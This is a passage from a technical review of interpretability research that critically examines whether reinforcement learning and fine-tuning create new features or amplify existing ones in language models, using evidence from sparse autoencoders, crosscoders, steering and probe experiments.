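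An unmatched latent may also come from dividing up the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. The latents that almost never reappeared still spanned much the same region of activation space in each run. That region is large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the residual stream's, so some overlap is unsurprising. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) provides more direct evidence by translating maps of how latents influence one another from one seed to another. The translation reproduced 25% of the original map's squared size when each latent could correspond to only one latent in the other run, and 57% when each could correspond to a combination of up to 32.

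A strong effect on the model's output is not enough to show that an unmatched latent is a new concept. Gerasimov and colleagues give some support for considering only latents with large effects, since removing unstable latents barely changed GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents can be the least reliable. In the five models they found most affected, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important latents failed to reappear with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Many of these top latents were reconstructing the same massive component in different ways. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training, most of the top 50 did reappear.

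### Trigger and readout

Comparing active latents gives good evidence about the trigger only if both models read the same text in the same format and the turnover in latents exceeds what an equally large random change would cause. Despite its difference in format, the refusal experiment gives stronger evidence than the drift ratios because the latents chosen from chat activations controlled refusal, while those chosen from base activations mostly didn't. Random switching between latents would be unlikely to produce that result.

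SAE transfer doesn't test the readout. When researchers splice a reconstruction into the chat model, the chat model's later layers process both the original activation and the reconstruction, so any change fine-tuning made to those layers affects both sides of the comparison. On any given text, a change confined to layers after the SAE's wouldn't change the variance explained or which latents are active.

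The refusal experiment does not resolve the question about the readout either, because Galichin and colleagues intervened only in the chat model. Adding the same combination of 64 latents to base Gemma 2 2B would test this, although a null result would be as ambiguous as the one for backtracking in Llama.

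## Reinforcement learning on mathematics: features called amplified in one study and new in another

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, most often in mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues found that a base model's own parts recover most of what this training adds, but not most of what distillation adds. Two studies followed individual features during the training and disagree about whether it creates new ones. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude that the training mainly amplifies formatting features the model already had. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports thirteen features that training appears to build from scratch.

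Both teams used small Qwen2.5 models and trained them mainly with GRPO, but most of their other choices differed. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| | Du and colleagues | Sample-difficulty study |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Source of the SAE's training activations | The starting model and all later checkpoints | The final checkpoint only |
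| Layer | 27 | 16 |
| Measure of change | A latent's average activation | ReasonScore |
| Verdict | Old features amplified | Some features new |

The starting model in the first study had already been through chat tuning, so "inherited" there means only that a feature predates reinforcement learning.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

If researchers train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, they can't easily tell which latents correspond. If they train one only on the starting model, it may lack a direction that appears later. Du and colleagues avoided both problems with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They saved the model every 50 steps up to step 600, pooled activations from all 13 versions and trained one SAE on them, with 12,288 latents of which 32 are active at a time. Each latent then has the same direction at every checkpoint, and its drift is the change in its average activation:

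$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(\text{final}) - \bar a_f(\text{start})$$

In principle, this design can reveal a new feature as a latent that starts at zero and becomes active later. But a direction that already existed would look the same if the test prompts didn't activate it at first.

Most of the drift occurred in about ten latents. The ones that grew respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps. The ones that shrank respond to the people, objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text. About 86% of the total growth occurred in the first 50 training steps. The largest drift was nearly five times as great at layer 27 as at layer 6, but the comparison is rough because each layer had its own dictionary.

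The SAE was trained only on the last token of each prompt, but Du and colleagues used it to interpret the tokens in the answers. An SAE trained on one position may describe others poorly.

### What a dictionary that misses half the variance can rule out

The SAE left 52.1% of the variance unexplained in the starting model and 53.9% in the final one. During training, the overlap with the starting model's active latents fell from 1 to 0.716, measured as the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either. If Du and colleagues calculated this separately for each prompt, about 27 of the 32 active latents stayed the same. The other five, or 16%, are slightly less than the share that usually changed when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun.

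The nearly constant reconstruction score might suggest that training added nothing the dictionary lacks. But suppose it added a component with variance $v$, as a share of the original variance, and the dictionary missed that component entirely. The unexplained share would match the observed value if

$$\frac{0.521 + v}{1 + v} = 0.539, \qquad \text{so } v \approx 0.039$$

The data are therefore consistent with a new component whose variance is almost 4% of the total original variance. Because this training made only small changes overall, a component of that size could contain everything that matters.

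Pooling the checkpoints makes such a miss less likely, because the SAE was also trained on activations from the later models. But training assigns latents to whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, and a weak direction that appears only in late checkpoints reduces it very little. The dictionary can show that formatting latents changed the most among the features it captured, but it can't rule out new features in the half it missed. Minder and colleagues' experiment with the reconstruction error would be a better test. One could add only the trained model's error to the starting model's reconstruction and measure how much of the improvement follows.

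### Steering towards the answer tag

The reward required a correct answer inside an answer tag or a LaTeX box, so Du and colleagues graded each answer in three ways. Strict accuracy counts correct answers inside a tag or box, lenient accuracy counts correct answers with or without one, and the tag rate counts all answers inside a tag or box, correct or not. They then added the directions of the amplified latents, with strength $\alpha$, to the starting model's activations at layer 27.

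| | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered, $\alpha = 10$ | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, $\alpha = 15$ | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues state in the abstract that steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain, but they never show how they calculated this. At the best steering strength, steering recovers about 113% of the gap in strict accuracy and 115% of the gap in tag rate. At $\alpha = 15$, it recovers 53% and 85%. None of these values is an obvious source for the 80% figure. The confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems, so the steered model's lead over the trained model in strict accuracy amounts to two problems, which is too few to show a real difference.

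Most of this improvement is in formatting. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate. If only the tag rate had changed, that product would have risen from 2.5% to 14.7%, which is nearly 90% of its rise to 16.4% when lenient accuracy changes too. In one of the paper's examples, the starting model gets the correct answer, 7, but leaves out the wrapper, while the trained model does almost the same arithmetic and includes the wrapper.

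The starting model already used the wrapper in 9% of its answers, so this looks like reweighting. The steering experiment adds less support than it appears to, because layer 27 is at or next to the end of this 28-layer model. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction worked from layer 10, so many later layers had to convert it into behaviour. Directions added at layer 27 may simply raise the scores of line breaks and delimiters. Random directions did not have the same effect, so the choice of latents matters, but the experiment tests only the last step before the output.

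The experiment also covers only short training. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the tag rate reached 98.3% and lenient accuracy rose from the starting model's 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, but they did not use steering to test whether old features could reproduce it.

### Arithmetic features that the starting model cannot use

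Du and colleagues also looked for latents involved in the calculation itself. They selected a small set, called R, of latents that were strongly active in the starting model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard problems from trivial ones, grew on four mathematics benchmarks, and dominated the later part of an answer.

Ablating R in the trained model reduced lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH500. Ablating a set of formatting latents changed accuracy by less than one point. Without R, the model still wrote orderly steps but got numbers wrong, while its results on general knowledge and logical deduction hardly changed. But holding R at a fixed level of activation in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning.

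The two results are compatible, because removing one part can break a computation that the part can't perform alone. Du and colleagues suggest that R has to stay active throughout the answer, as it does in the trained model; in the starting model it fades. But holding R at a fixed level also keeps it active, and this hardly helped, so something else must be missing too.

R's latents may need to vary from token to token. For example, a latent that signals a carry in addition is useful only if it is active when there is a carry. Fixing it at one level erases that information, as ablation does. A better transplant would copy R's values from the trained model, token by token, while both models read the same text. If the starting model then calculated better, training would have mainly changed what activates R. If it didn't, the difference would lie in the readout or in other signals that R depends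 on.

The 34-point gain may also be the wrong comparison. In the five training runs for which Du and colleagues report both kinds of accuracy, lenient accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 1 to 10 points, and strict accuracy rose by at most 23. If much of the 34-point gain came from formatting, arithmetic features could not have recovered that part, and 6 points might be a large share of the rest.

The first selection criterion implies that R isn't new, since its latents had to be active in the starting model, and the ablation doesn't show otherwise. Removing R also lowered the GSM8K score by more than any of those five runs gained in lenient accuracy. R therefore probably supports arithmetic that the starting model could already do. Ablating R in that model would confirm this.

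### ReasonScore and the thirteen emerging features

The evidence for new features depends on a different measure. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, introduced ReasonScore on the hypothesis that words people use when they reason, which reasoning models also use, mark moments of reasoning inside the model. The sample-difficulty study calculates it for latent $i$ at training step $\tau$ as

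$$\text{ReasonScore}_i(\tau) = \frac{\mu_i^{+}(\tau)}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}(\tau)}\, H_i(\tau)^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}(\tau)}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}(\tau)}$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ and $\mu_i^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on a list of reasoning words and on all other tokens. Dividing by the sums turns both into shares of the dictionary's total activation. $H_i$ is 1 if the latent is equally active on every group of reasoning words and 0 if it is active on only one, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly $H_i$ affects the score. A latent therefore scores high only if it is active on many kinds of reasoning words and on little else.

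The researchers trained their dictionary of 24,576 latents on the final checkpoint, step 58, and applied it unchanged to 29 checkpoints from step 2 to step 58. The dictionary is a variant of the SAE that encourages some latents to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. Thirteen latents had scores near zero in the first few checkpoints and clearly positive scores at the end. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is", another to openings such as "Identify the condition", a third to "we can write", and a fourth to words such as "test" and "using". The researchers conclude that the starting model lacked these behaviours and that training built them.

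A latent can be active and still score near zero, because the score is a difference. If $H_i = 1$, a latent with 0.10% of the total activation on reasoning words and 0.10% on other tokens scores zero, though it is active throughout the text. If its share on other tokens then falls to 0.05%, its score becomes positive without any extra activity on reasoning words. A latent that responds to only one group of words can't score above zero, however active it is. Any of the thirteen latents could therefore have existed from the start and only become more selective. Their raw activations would help settle this, but the published curves show only the scores.

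The results also depend on the text used to score the checkpoints, which the paper doesn't specify. If the researchers scored each checkpoint on its own answers, a latent for "The final answer is" would score low at first simply because the early model seldom wrote that phrase. Scoring every checkpoint on the same text would rule out this explanation.

Training the dictionary on the final checkpoint creates a further bias. Its latents are fitted to the final model, so they will tend to fit each checkpoint better as training approaches step 58, and some scores could rise for this reason alone. The researchers could measure the effect by training a second dictionary on the earliest checkpoint and following its latents backwards from step 58. If as many latents "emerged" in that direction, the original thirteen latents would not be evidence of construction.

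A more direct test would run the starting model on answers written by the trained model. If the latent for "The final answer is" also became active in the starting model, the representation would have existed before training, and training would only have made the phrase more common. That would closely resemble what Du and colleagues found for answer tags and step boundaries. The two studies may have reported much the same change under different names, amplification and emergence.

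### Whether the new features are about reasoning

ReasonScore selects latents by the words they respond to, so a high-scoring latent may detect only those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this problem in latents chosen by a related method, which picks latents that are more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Depending on the setting, this alone increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the latents.

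They then tested 248 of the remaining latents by having a language model write counterexamples, such as paraphrased reasoning that no longer activated the latent. None passed as a genuine reasoning feature, which is not very surprising because the language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. The result for inserted tokens is more relevant here, and ReasonScore should be at least as likely to select word detectors because it uses a word list.

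The sample-difficulty study also gives evidence that emerging features are a poor sign of better reasoning. The researchers sorted the training problems into three groups by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts, trained a separate model on each group, and counted the latents whose scores rose in only one of the runs.

| Training problems | Solved by the starting model | Latents that emerged only here | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
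|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 30.9% |
| Easy | 8 of 8 attempts | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 1 to 7 attempts | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard | 0 attempts | 35 | 31.9% |

Training on the hard problems produced by far the most new latents but almost no improvement. The researchers suspect that many of the 35 latents are statistical artefacts. Their examples also show that this training sometimes rewarded correct answers reached without valid reasoning.

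They also used latents with high ReasonScores to guide further training, which raised average accuracy to 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. More than three quarters of that difference comes from the AIME 2024 competition, where the gain amounts to two more problems out of 30. Even a larger gain would show only that the latents are a useful training signal, not that the starting model lacked them.

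### Solving the same problems by repeated sampling

Researchers can also look for inherited ability without opening the model. They sample many answers to each problem and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but solved after reinforcement learning. They sampled the starting model 64 times on each problem. Its pass@1 was 23.5%, its pass@8 was 78%, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

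A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so a single success is weak evidence that it can solve a problem. But the average success rate of 23.5% is too high for luck to explain most of these results. The starting model could evidently solve typical problems in this set, though not reliably. GSM8K is relatively easy, so these results don't show whether the same is true of competition problems that a starting model almost never solves.

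The result is strong evidence against a new ability on these problems, but weak evidence against a new mechanism. Suppose a model solves a problem only when it checks its units, which it does in a quarter of its answers. If training adds a new trigger that makes it check every time, pass@1 rises from 25% to 100% while pass@64 stays almost the same. Making an existing trigger more sensitive, or replacing an unreliable computation with a reliable new one, would produce the same scores.

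Prompting is another behavioural check. When Du and colleagues showed the starting model a few solved examples, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. Examples don't change the weights, so the model must already have had what it needed for this gain. On MATH500, examples closed only 36% of the gap between the starting and trained models. But they also reduced the trained model's accuracy from 61.4% to 45.0%, so they may have limited the starting model's gain.

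Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, during reinforcement learning. They cite Yue and colleagues, who found that this training raised first-try accuracy but reduced the range of problems a model eventually solved. In OLMo-2-1B, first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the rise in pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high initial value supports this, but a rise would, if anything, suggest that the model gained something. They measured pass@256 on only 128 problems, so the rise is about three problems and could easily be chance.

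### Planted errors in OLMo-2-1B

Bangera and Gupta also tested whether reinforcement learning improved the model's internal recognition of mistakes. They took problems the model had solved, planted an arithmetic error in an early step, and let the model continue. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to distinguish the corrupted solutions from the originals.

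The main measurement came from layer 11 of 16, at a number in the step that depended on the corrupted one. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random corrupted case above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the main type of error, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. Results for two other types of error were similarly flat.

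A flat line could mean that the method can't detect changes, so Bangera and Gupta trained probes to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones on clean solutions. AUROC reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was near chance at the intermediate steps. The method can therefore detect some effects of training, and their location at the answer agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that formatting near the output changed most.

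However, the study's 13 checkpoints run from step 200 to step 2,600, with none from before reinforcement learning. In Du and colleagues' model, most of the growth in features had happened by step 50. If OLMo-2-1B changed as quickly, Bangera and Gupta's first measurement came too late to detect it. First-try accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points over the period studied, so there was little improvement for any internal change to explain.

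The flat probe scores also don't settle whether training changed how the model uses the error signal. A probe can show that information about an error is present, but not that the model uses it, so reinforcement learning could have left the signal intact and taught later layers to act on it. Bangera and Gupta's procedure already labels whether the model repaired each planted error or carried it through to a wrong answer. If the repair rate rose across checkpoints while the probe scores stayed flat, that would be evidence that the model's use of the signal had changed.

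## Tool use learned by reinforcement learning: an exclusive feature and a base model that improves

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, by writing a call in a fixed format that other software carries out. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained this way (the RL model), using crosscoders that reserve some of their latents for each model. Amplifying one latent reserved for the RL model made it call tools far more often, which suggests that training added something specific to it. But replacing the base model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstructions made the base model begin to name tools too, which suggests that the two models share part of the ability. The crosscoders' reconstruction error also poorly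 predicted how much their reconstructions improved the RL model's tool calls.

### Rewards for form and content

The training method comes from *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models with GRPO on 4,000 examples. Each prompt contains a list of available tools and instructions to write reasoning, then a tool call, a reply to the user, or both, with markers around each part. The format reward is 1 if the required parts appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, depending on how well the call's tool names, parameter names and values match a reference call.

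Shportko and colleagues scored the two aspects more simply. Format accuracy is the share of answers that contain a call marker and a field for the tool's name. Tool correctness is the share in which that name approximately matches a tool listed in the prompt. An answer can therefore count as correct even if it names the wrong tool or gives the wrong arguments.

### Latents reserved for one model

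An ordinary crosscoder favours shared latents, so concepts that only one model has compete for latents in the dictionary. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the latents exclusive to one model tend to activate on many tokens and mix several concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated feature crosscoder to protect exclusive latents from this competition. Before training, they divide the dictionary into one set for each model and a shared set. For an RL model and its base model, the reconstructions are

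$$\hat{x}^{\text{RL}} = \sum_{i \in E_{\text{RL}} \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{\text{RL}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_{i \in E_{\text{base}} \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}$$

where $E_{\text{RL}}$ and $E_{\text{base}}$ are the exclusive sets and $S$ is the shared set. A latent in $E_{\text{RL}}$ has no direction in the base model and gets no training signal from the base model's error.

Its relative decoder norm is therefore exactly 1, whatever it represents. With 8,192 latents and 10% reserved for each model, the crosscoder has 819 latents exclusive to each model and 6,554 shared ones. These counts would be the same even if the two models were identical. Training determines only what the exclusive latents represent, so the "exclusive" label alone can't show that the base model lacks a concept.

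A concept the two models share can still end up in the exclusive sets, as one latent for the RL model and a matching one for the base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered these "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. Shportko and colleagues also compare a base model with a fine-tuned one, but Jiralerspong and Bricken developed the method mainly for unrelated models, and found that most exclusive latents didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The method also produced more false positives than an ordinary crosscoder in tests on synthetic data.

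Even strong evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Anthropic's summary describes a latent in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party as absent from the American models. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no matching direction, and leave open whether it has the concept. They also checked exclusivity without relying on the dictionary. They used model stitching to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Shportko and colleagues steered only the RL model, so they couldn't make this comparison.

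They do offer geometric evidence in a two-dimensional map of the latents' directions. The exclusive latents form a separate group, whereas the latents with the most extreme norms in an ordinary crosscoder are scattered among the rest. But if each point combines a latent's directions in both models, the zeros imposed on the exclusive latents could cause much of this separation. For example, if an exclusive latent and a shared latent have the same direction in the RL model, and the shared latent's vectors in the two models are equally long, the cosine between the latents' combined vectors would be only 0.71.

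### Reconstructions that change behaviour

Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders, 12 ordinary and 36 with reserved latents, on layer 13 of 36. They varied the dictionary size, the number of active latents, the exclusive share and the penalties, then tested both models on 100 held-out prompts, with and without reconstruction.

| | RL model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool correctness, original activations | 19% | 0% |
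| Tool correctness, reconstructed activations (average) | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| Gain in points, with standard deviation across crosscoders | 31.1 ± 9.7 | 6.8 ± 5.0 |

The RL model improved with all 48 crosscoders, whereas a faithful reconstruction would have left both models' scores unchanged. On the gap-recovered metric, the reconstructed base model closes 36% of the original 19-point gap, and the reconstructed RL model scores 264%. The reconstruction is therefore itself an intervention, and the fidelity metrics can't be interpreted in the usual way.

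The researchers suggest that limiting the number of active latents removes noise and keeps the signal for tool calls. Another explanation is that half of the training text came from ToolRL's examples, so the dictionary may shift any activation towards what is typical of tool-calling text. According to the model card for one of the crosscoders, *cc-D8k-nol1-k45* by the user antebe1, training used only the last token of each sample. If all 48 crosscoders were trained this way, each learned from about 80,000 pairs of activations, repeated about 115 times, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs. A dictionary trained on so few positions could easily distort activations at other positions.

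Across the 48 crosscoders, training error had a correlation of only 0.08 with the RL model's gain (95% interval −0.21 to 0.36). Even at the top of that interval, differences in error would account for just 13% of the variation in the gain. This is not very surprising, because the error also covers directions unrelated to tool calls. The error doesn't explain the base model's gain either. Ordinary and dedicated crosscoders had the same average error, 0.031, but the base model gained 8.9 points with ordinary crosscoders and 6.1 with dedicated ones. That difference could be chance ($p = 0.12$), so it is only weak evidence that reserving latents keeps the ability out of the base model.

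### One latent or thirty-three

To choose latents for steering, Shportko and colleagues ranked them by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general text. They then amplified a chosen set $C$ in the RL model:

$$x^{\text{RL}} \leftarrow x^{\text{RL}} + \sum_{i \in C} (\alpha - 1)\, f_i\, d_i^{\text{RL}}$$

This adds a push only where the latent is already active. The table gives the best result over several strengths $\alpha$, with 40 prompts for each combination.

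| Latents amplified | Number | Gain in tool correctness (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the RL model | 1 | 65.0 | 47.9 to 82.1 |
| Shared | 1 | 32.5 | 7.0 to 58.0 |
| Shared | 38 | 62.5 | 43.8 to 81.2 |
| From an ordinary crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 | 27.0 to 68.0 |
| From an ordinary crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 | 41.5 to 73.5 |
| From an ordinary crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 | 53.5 to 86.5 |

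The researchers emphasise that one exclusive latent nearly matches 33 latents from the ordinary crosscoder. But just two of the ordinary crosscoder's latents are enough to gain 57.5 points, and the intervals are too wide for the difference between 57.5 and 65 to mean much. The researchers also picked the best of many combinations without retesting them on new prompts, so the highest gains are probably overestimates.

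The starting score for these gains is unclear. If it is the original 19%, steering raised tool correctness by 65 points to about 84%. Plain reconstruction by the same dedicated crosscoder, with no latent amplified, had already raised the RL model's score to 57%, so it would account for 38 of those points. The starting score can't be 57%, because adding 65 points would exceed 100%.

The steering experiment also lacks a control for general disturbance. At $\alpha = 32$, the researchers add 31 times the latent's normal contribution, and a random vector of the same size might also have some effect. They report that amplifying latents exclusive to the base model had no effect, but those latents have no direction in the RL model, so the intervention added nothing. The researchers treat this result only as a check that their code works.

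*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* claims, in the abstract on its ICML listing, that the exclusive latents "causally mediate" tool calling. Showing that the model normally depends on a latent would take an ablation, because amplifying the latent doesn't test this.

Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, ran such a test on Qwen3-4B and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The latents that looked specific to one model reappeared with other random seeds, but ablating them had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of a random control of the same size. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders produced latents that looked specific to one model, whereas a dedicated crosscoder would still have its fixed number of exclusive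 latents. They used a different task and kind of crosscoder, so their result doesn't contradict the tool-use result, but it shows why ablation and a random control are needed.

Even a successful ablation would not show whether the base model has the same direction with the same meaning, represented by a twin latent in its own exclusive set. Amplifying the RL model's latent would give the same result either way. Researchers could check by applying latent scaling to the base model's activations, or by adding the direction to the base model and observing its behaviour.

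### Calling a tool without a request

The paper's example of successful steering raises a further doubt about what the latent does. The prompt, as described, lists seven functions for lists and text and explains the output format, but includes no user request. With plain reconstruction, the RL model replies that the request isn't clear and asks for more details. After steering, it invents a user request to split a list into chunks of two and writes a correct call to the function that does so. The first answer counts as a failure and the second as a success.

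Qian and colleagues treat such restraint as a strength. In one example, a user asks for a cinema ticket without naming the film, and the trained model asks which film instead of calling a tool. If many of the test prompts lack a request, this could help explain why a model trained to call tools does so on only 19% of them. The 200-token limit per answer might also contribute, since the model has to write its reasoning before the call.

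The latent may therefore increase the model's readiness to call a tool more than its ability to use one. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the tendency to make calls, and that they did not search for a prompt that would elicit the base model's best tool use. One could also test whether the steered model still rejects irrelevant tools. In Qian and colleagues' evaluation, the 3B model trained by reinforcement learning rejected them in 85% of cases. A version trained only to imitate 400 examples rejected them in 8%, although it recognised relevant tools 94% of the time.

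### How the signal could reach the base model

The crosscoder used for steering, in which one exclusive latent had a large effect, also produced the largest gain in the base model, from 0% to 20%. A different crosscoder produced the largest gain in the RL model, from 19% to 83%, but left the base model at 0%. The size of the base model's gain therefore depends heavily on how the researchers trained the crosscoder.

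Shportko and colleagues call this gain "capability spillover" and attribute it to the shared latents. Joint training, they argue, spreads the intention to call a tool across the shared directions, and reconstruction then adds it to the base model's activations. The crosscoder's encoder suggests a more direct route. According to antebe1's model card, it applies separate weights to the two models' activations and adds the results:

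$$u_i = w_i^{\text{RL}} \cdot x^{\text{RL}} + w_i^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}}$$

The latents with the largest positive $u_i$ become active. If the RL model processes the same prompt during the base model's test, its activation $x^{\text{RL}}$ helps determine which shared latents are active, and the decoder passes those to the base model. The base model would then receive information from the RL model at every reconstructed position, much as in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids. The paper doesn't specify what the RL input contained in this test.

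If the input was zero or a copy of the base model's activation, only the learned weights could have carried information from training. The gain would then be better evidence that the base model already had something useful, because training fits the shared base directions to the base model's activations. In either case, the base model's original later layers turned the reconstruction into the name of a tool, so the fine-tuned model would have inherited at least part of the readout.

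But the base model's improvement may not have depended on anything from the RL model. Its score started at zero, so any disturbance that occasionally made it mention a listed tool would raise the score. To test this, researchers could train an ordinary SAE on the base model alone, using the same text, and measure how much its reconstructions raise the score.

With all 48 crosscoders, the base model's format accuracy stayed at 0%, since it sometimes named a tool in ordinary prose but never wrote a call in the required form. Shportko and colleagues infer that the two models partly share how they choose a tool, but that the mechanism for producing the exact format is specific to the RL model. Their descriptions of the exclusive latents fit this inference, because the one they steered responds to the structure of a tool call followed by a reply. The evidence about format is stronger than the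 evidence about choice, because copying any tool's name from the prompt counts as a correct choice.

### Penalising the exclusive latents

The researchers penalized the activity of exclusive latents in half of the dedicated crosscoders. They reasoned that if those latents held everything that distinguishes the RL model, the penalty should mostly remove redundant signal. If the shared latents could carry the same information, it would move there instead.

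A shared latent can function as an exclusive one if its base direction is zero. Without the extra penalty, exclusive latents have no penalty and shared latents have a penalty of 0.001 per unit of activity, so training favours the exclusive ones. The extra penalty removes that advantage by raising the rate for exclusive latents to 0.001. A latent in the shared set can also acquire a base direction, and will do so if that reduces the base model's error. Reconstruction could then carry the latent's signal into the base model. If this explanation is right, the extra penalty should reduce the RL model's gain and increase the base model's.

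Each cell in the table gives the average gain in points for six crosscoders, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Share reserved for each model | RL model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28.2 → 26.8 | 6.5 → 5.5 |
| 5% | 34.8 → 25.8 | 4.2 → 4.7 |
| 10% | 35.2 → 32.0 | 6.5 → 9.5 |

The RL model's gain falls in every row, but the base model's gain rises clearly only in the last, so there is little evidence that the signal moved. Much of the fall also comes from a few crosscoders. In the 10% group, one crosscoder gained 64 points without the penalty, while its counterpart with the penalty gained 25. Without that pair, the group's average would have risen from 29.4 to 33.4.

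Taken literally, the published formula applies the extra penalty to shared latents too, at twice the rate it applies to exclusive ones, although the text describes the penalty as specific to the exclusive sets. If the code follows the formula, the penalty would not favor moving anything into the shared set during training.

### Which model counts as the base

Some of what the crosscoder assigned to reinforcement learning may come from earlier training. Shportko and colleagues compared the RL model with plain Qwen2.5-3B, but Qian and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already chat-tuned. If the released model was trained the way Qian and colleagues describe, the exclusive latents could represent changes from either chat tuning or reinforcement learning.

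The instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, could already call tools before reinforcement learning. It scored 33% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and 52% on API-Bank, two tests of tool use, and reinforcement learning raised these scores to 53% and 67%. A crosscoder trained on this model and the RL model would isolate the changes from reinforcement learning.

The choice of starting model can reverse a result. Savianto, in *OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder (layer 12, TopK k=64)*, an unreviewed model card, reports that the latents that reinforcement learning changed most were about twice as selective for reasoning as those it left unchanged. Across all the training after the base model, the latents that changed most were instead less selective for reasoning.

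## Activations and layers moved between models: verdicts that depend on donor and recipient

Shportko and colleagues amplified a tool-calling latent only in the model it came from. Researchers can learn more by moving a component into the other model, but the verdict then depends on which model is the donor and which is the recipient. For example, the backtracking direction derived from the base Llama model worked in the distilled model but not in the base model itself. Results from larger transplants, such as the outputs of attention heads or a whole block of layers, can depend just as much on the direction of transfer.

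Moving an activation is also different from moving a layer. An activation is the result of everything the donor has computed up to that point, so if it improves the recipient, the improvement could come from any of the donor's earlier layers. A moved layer brings only its own computation, and it may fail in the base model because the base model's earlier layers don't supply the kind of input it was trained on.

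### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why training on arithmetic made a model better at an unrelated task. In that task, the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

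The researchers first searched the base model, Llama-7B, for the attention heads that do this. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another. The researchers used path patching, which replaces the signal between two heads with the signal from a scrambled prompt and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. They found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. The first group reads the structure of the sentence, the second detects the position of the correct object in the list, and the third passes that position to the end of the prompt. The last group, the value fetchers, uses the position to find the object and copy its name.

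To test whether fine-tuned models use the same circuit, the researchers kept these 72 heads and replaced each remaining head's output with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
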